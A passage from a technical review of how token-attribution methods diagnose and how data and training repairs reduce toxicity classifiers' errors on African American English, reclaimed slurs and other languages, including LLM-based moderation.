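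Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which predicted from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models of each kind, used 70 of each to train the second classifier, and tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

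With integrated gradients, the judge was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second set, it did almost as well on images that had no cue and did not belong to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues say people could see no obvious sign of a problem in the heatmaps for those images.

This result is compatible with the finding about people, but it offers an analyst little immediate help. The judge learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue it later had to detect, and somebody investigating an unknown cue has no such set of models. Both studies also used images, so how often people overlook unsuspected cues in text is still unknown.

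### Explanation quality across groups

A method that is faithful on average may be less faithful for some groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested this for gender with five language models and six explanation methods. The three tasks were to identify the gender in a sentence, to detect a stereotype, and to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The first two tasks used pairs such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". Seven measures covered how faithful the scores were, how concentrated they were on a few tokens, and how stable they were under small changes to the input.

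Explanation quality differed significantly by gender in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run. Chance alone would produce about 5%. In 54.8% of the combinations, the gap was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, usually considered a small effect. Neither gender consistently got the better explanations. The models were about equally accurate for both genders on the gender-identification data, so equal accuracy does not guarantee equally good explanations.

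Dhaini and colleagues then trained two of the models from scratch on the balanced gender-identification sentences. More than 80% of these runs still showed a significant gap, so the researchers conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to it.

The classifier's own rule could also make comprehensiveness differ by gender, even with a perfect explanation method. For example, a classifier could identify gender perfectly by predicting "female" when the text contains a word such as "she" or "her" and "male" otherwise. Masking "she" would change its prediction, but masking "he" would not. The choice of method still seems to affect some measures. With RoBERTa, the largest model, LIME and SHAP almost always concentrated their scores differently for the two genders in this task, while most gradient-based methods seldom did.

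Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for dialect. The closest work, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), compares the explanations that language models write when they answer questions in AAE and in Standard American English. The explanations for AAE questions used more words about perception and fewer that express certainty. But these explanations are generated text, so the difference in style is not evidence about whether token scores are faithful.

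### Other languages and scripts

Evidence from other languages mostly concerns plausibility. For *SAINT*, Yimam, Belay and colleagues (2026) collected between 1,498 and 1,879 posts and comments in each of four languages. One trained annotator per language marked the words that expressed sentiment. The researchers compared these marks with integrated gradients scores from six classifiers, using an F1 score where 100 is perfect agreement.

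| Language | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.05 | 13.24 |
| Hausa | 10.69 | 16.64 |
| Amharic | 8.17 | 23.28 |
| German | 10.04 | 23.53 |

Scarce training data can't fully explain the low agreement, because agreement was lowest for English with every classifier. The highest figure for Amharic came from a model trained on German text, so higher agreement is weak evidence of better understanding. The scoring rule may have lowered all the figures, because it counted any word scoring even slightly above zero as positive and any word scoring even slightly below zero as negative.

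Low agreement can also be a sign of faithfulness. If a classifier misclassifies a post, an accurate explanation will highlight words that a careful reader would not mark. Yimam and colleagues mention this problem, and some of their classifiers were often wrong. Their results show that an analyst shouldn't expect highlights to match a speaker's reasons, but they aren't grounds for trusting integrated gradients less in Hausa than in English.

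Even correct scores are useless if the reader can't tell which word each belongs to. Zia and Malik found that standard SHAP and LIME plots scramble words in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. They drew 200 words per language as plot labels, read them back with text-recognition software, and counted the characters that came out wrong. The error rate was 82% for Arabic, 84% for Persian and Hebrew, and 98% for Urdu.

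A common workaround cut the rate to about 1% for Arabic and Persian and 13% for Hebrew, but left Urdu at almost 100%. In June 2026 an update to Matplotlib, the underlying drawing software, fixed the default plots for Arabic and Persian but made the workaround garble words in all four languages. No error message appears, so an analyst who doesn't know the script might not notice.

### Checks before trusting the scores

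- Plant an invented token, and then a pair of tokens, in some of the training posts. Retrain the classifier and see whether the explanation method finds them in posts in the dialect.
- Compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the dialect posts and for comparable standard posts. Subtract the result for random scores from each before comparing them.
- Repeat the analysis with deleted words, mask tokens and real replacement words. Distrust any highlight that appears with only one of them.
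- If software wrote the replacement words, ask speakers of the dialect whether the texts still sound like the dialect and keep their meaning.
- Run the same method on a classifier that does not react when the suspected cue is added or removed. If it highlights the cue there too, the highlight is not evidence that a classifier relies on it.
- Compare some plot labels with the original posts, including their spelling and direction of writing.

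## Large language models as classifiers

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from labelled posts. A large language model can classify posts without this training. A developer writes a prompt that describes the task, adds the post, and reads the label from the model's reply. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to such models for moderation as Perspective API closes.

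### What the prompt changes

A moderation prompt usually contains instructions, a written policy and the post, all of which are input to the model. Suppose the policy allows reclaimed slurs, but the model still labels a friendly post containing one as toxic. The slur may have pushed the model towards "toxic", or the policy's exception may have had too little effect. To find out which, an analyst has to score the influence of the words in the policy as well as those in the post.

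The output also differs, because a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and generates its reply one token at a time. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) notes that many researchers treat the first generated token as the label. This works when the labels begin with different tokens, as "toxic" and "not toxic" do, but if every reply begins with "Label:", the analyst has to explain a later token instead.

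Long prompts also make explanations slow to compute, because LIME and SHAP may run the model on thousands of altered copies. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a small network to predict LIME or SHAP scores without the altered copies, which cut the time about a hundredfold. But its experiments used BERT classifiers, not prompted models, and a network trained to reproduce LIME's scores will also reproduce its errors.

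### Contrastive attribution

An ordinary token score for a language model explains the logit of one output token, such as "toxic". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that such scores can mix several influences, including what is grammatical at that point in the reply. Contrastive attribution instead explains why the model preferred one token to a named alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed it for language models. For a toxicity label, the quantity to explain is

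Δℓ = logit of "toxic" − logit of "not"

With leave-one-out, a token's contrastive score is the fall in Δℓ when that token disappears. These invented figures are for a prompt that ends with "sick ass beat":

| Text removed | Logit of "toxic" | Logit of "not" | Δℓ | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | | |
| "Reply with one label" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
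| "sick" | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The instruction gets the higher ordinary score because it makes both labels more likely than other replies, but its contrastive score is zero because it doesn't favour either label. "Sick" has the higher contrastive score because it accounts for most of the preference for "toxic". A Δℓ of 2.0 means "toxic" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "not".

Some moderation models already classify posts by comparing two logits. Google's ShieldGemma calculates the probability that a post breaks a policy from the logits of "Yes" and "No", so the probability is 0.5 when the two logits are equal.

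Token-level explanations are harder to use when the model writes out its reasoning before the label, because that reasoning becomes part of the input. If the model writes "this is an insult" and then "toxic", the word "insult" may get the highest score, and the analyst still has to find out which word in the post led the model to write "insult".

### How often the scores explain a failure

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried the method on failures from four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step computer tasks. They did not test it on dialect or toxicity.

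For each failure, the researchers looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to the correct answer. They found both, with a Δℓ above 1, for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. The most common obstacle was finding a suitable alternative. A two-label task largely avoids that problem because the other label is known in advance.

They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with Δℓ at the output and passes it back through the network until each input token has a score. In practice, this means multiplying each number in a token's embedding by a modified gradient of Δℓ and adding up the results. Tan and colleagues sorted the failures into three categories:

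- The token scores showed the problem.
- The token scores were unclear, but a graph of how scores passed between the network's layers showed the problem.
- Neither explained the failure.

An appendix covers 57 failures from three of the benchmarks, and the token scores explained 34 of them (60%). The percentages in the main text imply about 145 usable failures on those benchmarks, so the 57 may be only a subset. In mathematics, many failures remained unexplained even with the graph.

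Most of the explained failures resemble dialect errors, in which a classifier misses relevant cues or relies on spurious ones. In one set of 20 instruction-following failures, the model gave too little weight to relevant words in 70%, too much weight to irrelevant words in 5%, and did both in 25%. For example, a small model wrote a comma after being told not to use commas. The word "commas" in its instructions barely counted against that choice, whereas it clearly did in a larger model.

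These categories depend on human judgement. Two annotators agreed on the category for only 47% to 71% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their definitions. After the discussion, their agreement on coding failures reached 88%.

A masking test on 60 failures provides better evidence. Masking the highest-scoring tokens, 1.7 on average, moved the model away from the wrong token every time. Choosing tokens by simple gradients required masking 3.7 on average and sometimes failed. Tan and colleagues did not test masking random tokens, so the comparison shows which method is better but not how much either improves on chance.

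### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested eight models and Perspective on the 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. The posts contain the n-word, the f-word (here an anti-gay slur) or the b-word ("b\*tch"), with a hundred posts for each. Nearly half come from DynaHate, a dataset of examples that people invented to fool hate-speech classifiers. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming the author belonged to that community. The majority answer served as the correct label, and about 59% of the posts were labeled reclaimed.

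Four of the models are general-purpose: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. The other four are moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Some of these systems can't answer "reclaimed" or "derogatory", so Chance and Chang counted a flag as "derogatory".

The models' agreement with the community labels was low, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 over all 300 posts. Kappa was highest for the b-word and mixed for the f-word. For the n-word, nearly every value was negative, and the highest was Llama 3's 0.04. With only 100 posts per slur, chance can move kappa by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the negative values don't show that the models were worse than guessing. The Black annotators also disagreed with one another about many of the n-word posts, which limits how well any model could match the majority.

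Neither type of system was consistently better. WildGuard flagged every post with a reclaimed slur, but its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. Llama Guard 3 put nearly all the posts it flagged in its "hate" category, whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

A second, longer prompt defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It brought the labels of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the community's, but made those of Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the longer prompt, were more accurate than a system that always answered "reclaimed".

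The definitions may not account for all of the improvement, because the longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had done. The basic prompt had no such instruction. Testing the definitions and the instruction separately would show which mattered.

For ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. This changed the average probability of a violation as follows:

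| Posts | Reclaimed | Derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

ShieldGemma's F1 score for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but Chance and Chang argue that the model had just become less likely to flag anything. The n-word figures support this, because the probability fell almost as much for derogatory posts as for reclaimed ones. Overall, though, the fall was twice as large for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, so the evidence is less clear. Either way, the change makes ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

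### Why a stated reason is a weak diagnosis

Five of the systems also generated a reason for each label. Omni-Moderation normally returns only scores, so it is unclear how much its reasons reveal about its decisions. With the basic prompt, the reasons often mentioned details of the posts, such as laughing emojis, or described the slur's use as affectionate or playful. With the longer prompt, they mostly repeated its definitions. For all three slurs, "identity" became the most characteristic word in the reasons for "reclaimed" labels, and "camaraderie" and "pride" were also common.

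Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves. Word frequencies and label changes have no common scale, so "more" is only a loose comparison. The result is still a problem for anyone who uses stated reasons as a diagnosis. Suppose a model labels the same post "reclaimed" with both prompts, but cites the emojis the first time and camaraderie the second. The reasons alone don't show whether the model relied on different evidence each time or took the second reason from the prompt.

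The word "reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in the reasons for *derogatory* labels on n-word posts. The word counts ignore negation, so many of these reasons may have contained the phrase "not reclamatory". Stating that a post is not reclamatory still doesn't identify which of its words led to the *derogatory* label.

The order of the reply is another difficulty. The basic prompt asks for the label first and the reason last. A language model generates text from left to right, so the label can influence the reason but not the other way around.

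An analyst can test a model's stated reason as a hypothesis. If the reason mentions emojis, the analyst can delete them and see whether the label changes, then check whether the emojis have a high contrastive score for "reclaimed" over "derogatory". Chance and Chang analysed the wording of the reasons and left tests of such cues to later work.

### Knowing a word and using that knowledge

A model might misclassify slang because it doesn't know the word. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, tested this by asking four models to define queer slang. They collected 1,024 example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, and checked 200 of the definitions by hand:

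| Model | Correct, given only the word | Correct, given a sentence and told it was queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 90% |

Without context, the models tended to give the everyday meaning of words such as "bear", which can also mean a type of gay man. Claude had probably seen many of the sentences in training, though the correct definitions came from other sources.

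These results suggest that a model can define the slang in a post and still misclassify it. But a moderation prompt doesn't usually point out the slang word, and Denitto and Savoldi had removed harmful and vulgar examples. Some of the definitions also left out that a term was reclaimed or could be harmful when outsiders used it, which a moderator needs to know.

Their study also shows the limits of BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Definitions of words without context averaged about 0.85, even though roughly a quarter of those checked by hand were wrong. The average BERTScore of about 0.91 that Chance and Chang found between different models' reasons is therefore weak evidence that the models gave the same reasons.

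### How models represent African American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE). Another language model translated each tweet into Standard American English and then back into AAE. The six models labelled the sentiment of all three versions.

The last column of this table is a rough estimate from the study's published agreement rates:

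| Model | Label differs between AAE and standard versions | Label differs between the two AAE versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 21% | 8% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 22% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 47% |

The first four models changed far more labels after a change of dialect than after a rewrite within AAE, which is good evidence that dialect affected the labels. The last two changed labels almost as often between the two AAE versions as between dialects, so most of their inconsistency may have little to do with dialect.

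The study also found that all six models assigned higher probability to standard continuations of a tweet than to AAE ones. The gap was largest for tweets with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". The researchers identified such features with a word list adapted from Harris and colleagues, which, like the original, could not detect a missing "is". These results also don't show that negative concord would raise a toxicity score.

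To reduce the bias, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's activations (the values its layers compute) while it runs. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the standard version of a text from those for its AAE version, then averaged the differences over 7,000 pairs to get a "dialect direction". They added a small amount of this direction at the four layers that seemed to matter most for dialect preference.

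This approach could help with grammar that token scores miss. "She a nurse" has no token to score for the missing verb, but the sentence produces different activations in the model from "she is a nurse". However, the dialect direction averages over many dialect features, so it can't show which one caused an error.

Steering raised the share of tweets that got the same sentiment label in both dialects by 4 to 14 percentage points. In Phi-4, the share rose from 74% to 86%. This doesn't prove that the labels became more accurate, because a model that labeled every tweet neutral would score 100% on this measure.

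### Words or conduct?

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* argues that automated moderation still responds mainly to a message's form, such as its vocabulary, rather than to what the message does. On this view, moderation flags friendly slang and misses politely worded abuse for the same reason.

Its authors tested five open systems in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual versions. The systems had to separate hateful statements without slurs or swear words from harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. AUC here is the chance that a hateful sentence scores above a harmless one. These are the English results:

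| System | Hateful sentences missed | Harmless sentences flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 61% | 53% | 0.43* |
| Toxicity classifier | 42% | 52% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 15% | 41% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 9% | 26% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 1% | 61% | 0.87 |

\* Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences labelled correctly, because a keyword list gives no score.

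Individual native speakers had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 in English. Across all languages, the systems performed reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 comparisons, and the paper concludes that the systems' decisions depend largely on form.

That conclusion is too strong for the larger models. Performing worse than people doesn't show why a system fails. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 91% of English hateful sentences that contained no slurs or swear words and left about three-quarters of the harmless ones unflagged, which a list of bad words could not do. Average AUC across nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one, but AUC barely improved in Arabic and did not improve in Hindi written in Latin letters.

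The argument is more convincing for reclaimed slurs. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of HateCheck's English examples of reclaimed slurs, and WildGuard flagged all of the reclaimed posts in Chance and Chang's study. Contrastive attribution could test the claim with pairs such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." If "queer" pushes a model towards "toxic" equally in both sentences, the model is reacting to the word, but if it does so only in the second, the model is also using the context.

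The paper's authors all have ties to a company that develops behaviour-based detection. They did not test a behaviour-based system, AAE, or a general-purpose model with a moderation prompt.

### Model versions

| Study | Language models tested |
|---|---|
| Chance and Chang | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, WildLlama 7B (the "WildChat" model), Omni-Moderation (latest), Llama Guard 3 8B, ShieldGemma 9B, WildGuard |
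| Tan and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B to 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think |
| Denitto and Savoldi | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | The six open models in the sentiment table |
| *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* | Qwen3Guard 0.6B and 8B, PolyGuard 7B |

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Chance and Chang's general-purpose models date from 2024, as does GPT-4o-mini, which Dorn and colleagues tested on the Los Angeles tweets. Newer models may do better, since larger Qwen3 models avoided most of the instruction-following failures that Tan and colleagues found in the smallest one. But the Arabic and Hindi results show that a more capable model isn't necessarily better for every group of speakers. A model's name may not identify a fixed version, because "latest" can refer to a different model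 after an update. An analyst should record the exact version and date, and repeat the tests when the model or prompt changes.

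## Using a diagnosis to choose data and repairs

Token scores help distinguish failures that need different repairs. More training posts won't help much if annotators misread them all in the same way, and better labels won't teach a classifier slang that is missing from its data.

| Diagnosis | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| Misread cue, such as "sick" as praise | New posts that use the word in each of its senses |
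| Missed cue, such as "slaps" | New posts in which the slang carries the meaning |
| Spurious cue, such as "dnt" | A training penalty on the word's token score |
| Wrong label, such as "offensive" for "I saw his ass yesterday" | Relabelling by speakers of the dialect |
| Grammar without a token, such as "she a nurse" | Pairs of posts that differ only in the grammar and have the same label |

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, point out that removing something a model has learned is easier than adding new knowledge. For example, a penalty can make a classifier ignore "dnt" but can't give it the meaning of "slaps".

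### Why deleting the word is a poor repair

The quickest repair is to delete a suspect word from every post before classification. This can work for a word like "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick out irrelevant words in LIME explanations, removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The classifier generalised better after each of three rounds of this process.

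Most suspect words in dialect also have uses that matter to the label. If "ass" is deleted, a classifier can't recognise "you're an ass" as an insult. It may still learn the same mistaken association from words that often appear near "ass". Deleting words also doesn't fix errors caused by a missing verb.

Two experiments show how removing the names of social groups from text can weaken a classifier. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) replaced every such name in a set of Wikipedia comments with one special token. The toxicity classifier's F1 score fell from 0.728 to 0.607. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) deleted 25 group terms from posts on Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. Their classifier then flagged fewer harmless news articles, but the share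 of hateful posts it caught fell from 66.8% to 60.1%.

### How many posts to add

Suppose a training set contains 200 tweets that use "ass" as an intensifier, as in "a big ass sandwich", and annotators labelled 180 of them toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate the intensifier with toxicity.

If the labels are sound, the developer can add harmless examples. The number needed is

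new harmless tweets = T / s − N

where T is the number of toxic tweets with the cue, N is the total number with the cue, and s is the target share of toxic tweets. For a target of 50%, this is 180/0.5 − 200, or 160. The set would then have 180 toxic and 180 harmless tweets with the intensifier.

The labels need checking first. Suppose speakers of African American English (AAE) reread the 180 tweets labeled toxic and find 120 of them harmless. Only 60 of the 200 tweets, or 30%, are then toxic, so correcting the labels brings the share below the developer's 50% target without any new data.

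The added data should also match how often the word is toxic in real usage, rather than create an even split. Suppose AAE speakers label a random sample of tweets with the intensifier and find 10% toxic. A classifier trained on an even split could still learn that half of such tweets are toxic. If only 5% of its other training tweets are toxic, it would still treat the intensifier as strong evidence of abuse. Matching the 10% rate would take 1,600 new harmless tweets with the original labels, or 400 with the corrected ones. For a slur that is abusive in 90% of its uses, an even split would cause the opposite error, because the classifier would learn to give the word too little weight. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues more generally that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place and too much throws away meaningful information.

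This calculation assumes that the rest of the training set also follows real usage, which is often false. In the version of the Founta data that Zhou and colleagues used, 32,000 of the 86,000 tweets (37%) are toxic. If only 10% of the tweets with "ass" were toxic in such a set, the classifier could learn that the word makes a tweet more likely to be harmless. To avoid this, the developer would have to reduce the weight of all toxic posts or collect the whole set in realistic proportions.

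*TWGuard* (2026) provides some evidence from Taiwan. Its researchers retrained Llama Guard 3 on local prompts to chatbots, using one training set with a natural mix of labels and two balanced ones. The test set had 133 unsafe prompts and about 530 safe ones. These counts follow from the published rates:

| Training prompts | Share unsafe | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
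| None (original model) | – | 14 | 58 |
| 16,267 | 7% | 1 | 8 |
| 2,336, some of them machine-made variations | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 1,078 | 50% | 9 | 3 |

The natural mix gave the fewest false alarms but missed slightly more unsafe prompts. These differences involve only a handful of prompts, and the mix may not be the cause, because that training set was also much larger. The improvement over the original model is much clearer. About 69% of the unsafe prompts the original model missed used a gossipy question format from Taiwanese internet slang, and training on just 1,078 local examples nearly eliminated the misses. However, the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, which makes the task easier than real use.

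### Collecting the posts

For the "ass" example, the collection could go as follows:

1. **Search for the cue in each sense.** List the senses with AAE speakers, such as the intensifier, "his ass" meaning "him", the insult and the body part. Search unlabelled posts for "ass" and its variant spellings, and have a speaker record the sense in each post. A search only for harmless uses would teach the classifier that the word is always harmless.
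2. **Add random posts in the dialect.** Choose them without looking at the cue or the classifier's output. If an unsuspected problem affects 2% of dialect posts, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. The random posts also show how common each sense is.
3. **Ask in-group annotators for labels.** Mix the searched and random posts so that annotators don't expect a problem, and keep each person's answer.
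4. **Hold out a test set by author and date.** Put all posts by one author, and all copies of a retweet, on the same side of the split. Take the test posts from later months, because slang changes and a classifier should be tested on usage newer than its training data.
5. **Estimate error rates from the random test posts only.** Posts chosen for containing "ass" can show only whether the repair worked on "ass".

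Splitting by author matters because a few people can write much of a dataset. Halevy, Harris and colleagues note in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) that a single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well on a random split of that data by recognising three people's writing.

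The software that selects dialect posts needs checking too. Halevy and colleagues read 17 tweets that their own system had misclassified and that Blodgett and colleagues' model had marked as AAE. They judged that three were not AAE.

### Privacy and consent

People who post publicly have not necessarily agreed to appear in a dataset that labels their language as AAE or toxic. A search for swear words in one community's posts also produces a list of people whose words look bad out of context. In Chicago, where police already keep gang databases, such a list could do real harm if it leaked.

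Removing usernames does little to protect the people who wrote the tweets, because anyone can search for a tweet's exact words. Zhou and colleagues replaced the usernames in the tweets they printed but left the wording intact. A paraphrase or an invented example is safer in a publication. Data that links people's identities to their posts needs even more care. For one test, Zhou and colleagues used tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had supplied both their race and their Twitter handles.

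A developer still needs to know which posts share an author in order to split the data. The developer can give each author a random code, store the key separately, and then destroy it. The developer should also remove posts that their authors later delete. Before collecting the data, the developer should ask community members which uses they would accept.

Asking each author for permission is the most respectful approach, but those who agree may write differently from those who refuse. One compromise is to train on donated posts and check error rates on a small random sample held under strict access rules.

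### Correcting the labels

Halevy and colleagues attributed six of the 17 system errors they examined to wrong labels in the data. In five of these, the system had classified a tweet as harmless and the annotators had labelled it toxic. The sample is very small and the researchers were judging their own system, but the result shows how wrong test labels can make a good repair look like a failure.

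Zhou and colleagues compared relabelling with automatic methods meant to remove bias without correcting labels. To relabel, they used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in a style associated with white authors. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier classified its rewrite as non-toxic, they changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

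| Training method | False positive rate on AAE tweets | F1 on all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 92.3 |
| Extra training objective to discount dialect | 16.1% | 92.3 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 92.2 |
| Third that was hardest for the model to learn | 13.7% | 92.6 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 91.6 |

Relabelling did best on false positives, though it beat the strongest filter by only one point. Its advantage was clearer on the tweets by authors of known race. The gap between the percentages of African American and white authors' tweets that were flagged fell from 5.4 points to 3.7 with relabelling, but only to 5.3 with the filter.

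The procedure could only change labels from toxic to non-toxic, so some drop in flags was almost certain. In one rewrite, GPT-3 also replaced the n-word with "guy", which removed the word whose meaning was in dispute. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend relying on AAE speakers instead. Their experiment is still good evidence that label errors contribute to the problem, because crude corrections helped more than most automatic methods.

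### Penalties on token scores

When the labels are sound but the classifier relies on a spurious cue, a developer can penalise that reliance during training. Liu and Avci compute integrated gradients for each training comment and minimise

L = L_label + λ Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where L_label is the usual penalty for wrong labels, aᵢ is the token score of word i, tᵢ is the score the developer wants it to have, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers only the words on a list. For identity terms such as "gay", the target was 0. If "gay" has a score of 0.30, it adds 0.09λ to the loss, and a score of 0.10 adds only 0.01λ.

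A CNN trained on 95,692 Wikipedia comments without the penalty gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the scores were 0.141 and 0.144. F1 on the full test set rose from 0.728 to 0.752, so the repair avoided the loss in performance from replacing the words. However, training took 30 minutes instead of one.

Kennedy and colleagues apply a similar penalty to BERT. Their token score φ(w) is the average drop in the logit for "hate", relative to "non-hate", when word w is masked and a language model keeps varying the words around it. Averaging over different surroundings separates the effect of the word itself from its effect in a particular phrase. The loss is

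L = L_label + α Σ φ(w)²

summed over the group terms in the post. The classifier can still learn that a group's name matters in combination with hostile words. These are the results for Gab posts, along with the share of 12,500 *New York Times* articles that the classifier correctly left unflagged:

| Training method | Hateful posts found | F1 | News articles left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.8% | 67.9 | 77.8% |
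| Group terms deleted | 60.1% | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty protected harmless articles as effectively as deletion and let the classifier find many more hateful posts. But a penalty on listed words can make a classifier rely more on unlisted ones. After training, the words with the highest average scores included "poisoned" and "punished", which make some sense, but also "stayed", which had climbed 5,606 places. An analyst should therefore recompute the scores for all words after the repair.

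Neither of these experiments measured errors on AAE. Halevy and colleagues tried Kennedy and colleagues' method on AAE tweets, hoping it would help with "ass" constructions and the n-word, with mixed results. When the penalty used leave-one-out scores, the false positive rate on AAE tweets fell from 22.9% to 20.6% in the Founta data but rose from 30.0% to 39.2% in a combination of four datasets. The Founta test set had only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so one tweet changes the rate by about six percentage points.

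Their own repair sends any flagged AAE tweet to a second classifier, built from a language model further trained on unlabelled AAE tweets. This lowered the same two rates to 18.3% and 27.7%. The result supports adding dialect text even without labels, but the evidence comes from the same small groups of harmless tweets.

A classifier may also satisfy a penalty without changing which words it relies on. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained sentiment classifiers to give high attention to words that people had marked as reasons for the label. They then scored explanation methods on how well they ranked the marked words above others, with 100 as perfect. The score for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6, but the score for a method that traces information through the whole network stayed at about 58. The classifier had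 apparently moved its use of other words to lower layers, where the penalty did not apply.

Forcing the whole network to follow the marked words did change the scores from other methods, but F1 on familiar reviews fell from 94.4 to 91.1. These experiments encouraged reliance on good words, whereas a penalty discourages reliance on bad ones. The risk is similar, so an analyst should check a penalty with a method that was not used in training. Inserting the word into new posts is a good choice. The attention training on Chicago tweets passed this kind of check, since leave-one-out scores and insertion test results also improved.

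### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

A penalty on listed words can't cover a missing "is". Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead tried to hide the dialect as a whole. An encoder turns each tweet into numbers, a classifier uses them to predict toxicity, and an adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts to minimise

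0.05 × (toxicity loss) + 0.95 × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5)

A guess of 0.5 means the adversary can't tell. With the Founta data, the false positive rate for abuse on AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. But with the 2017 Davidson data, the false positive rate for offensive language rose from 38.3% to 42.6%.

Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. The larger problem is that toxicity and dialect are so closely correlated in such data that a classifier can hardly learn one while ignoring the other. The adversary's accuracy at detecting AAE fell by only 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other, and further training made the toxicity predictions much worse.

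*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020) likewise found that the success of simple repairs for AAE depended heavily on how the training set was built.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

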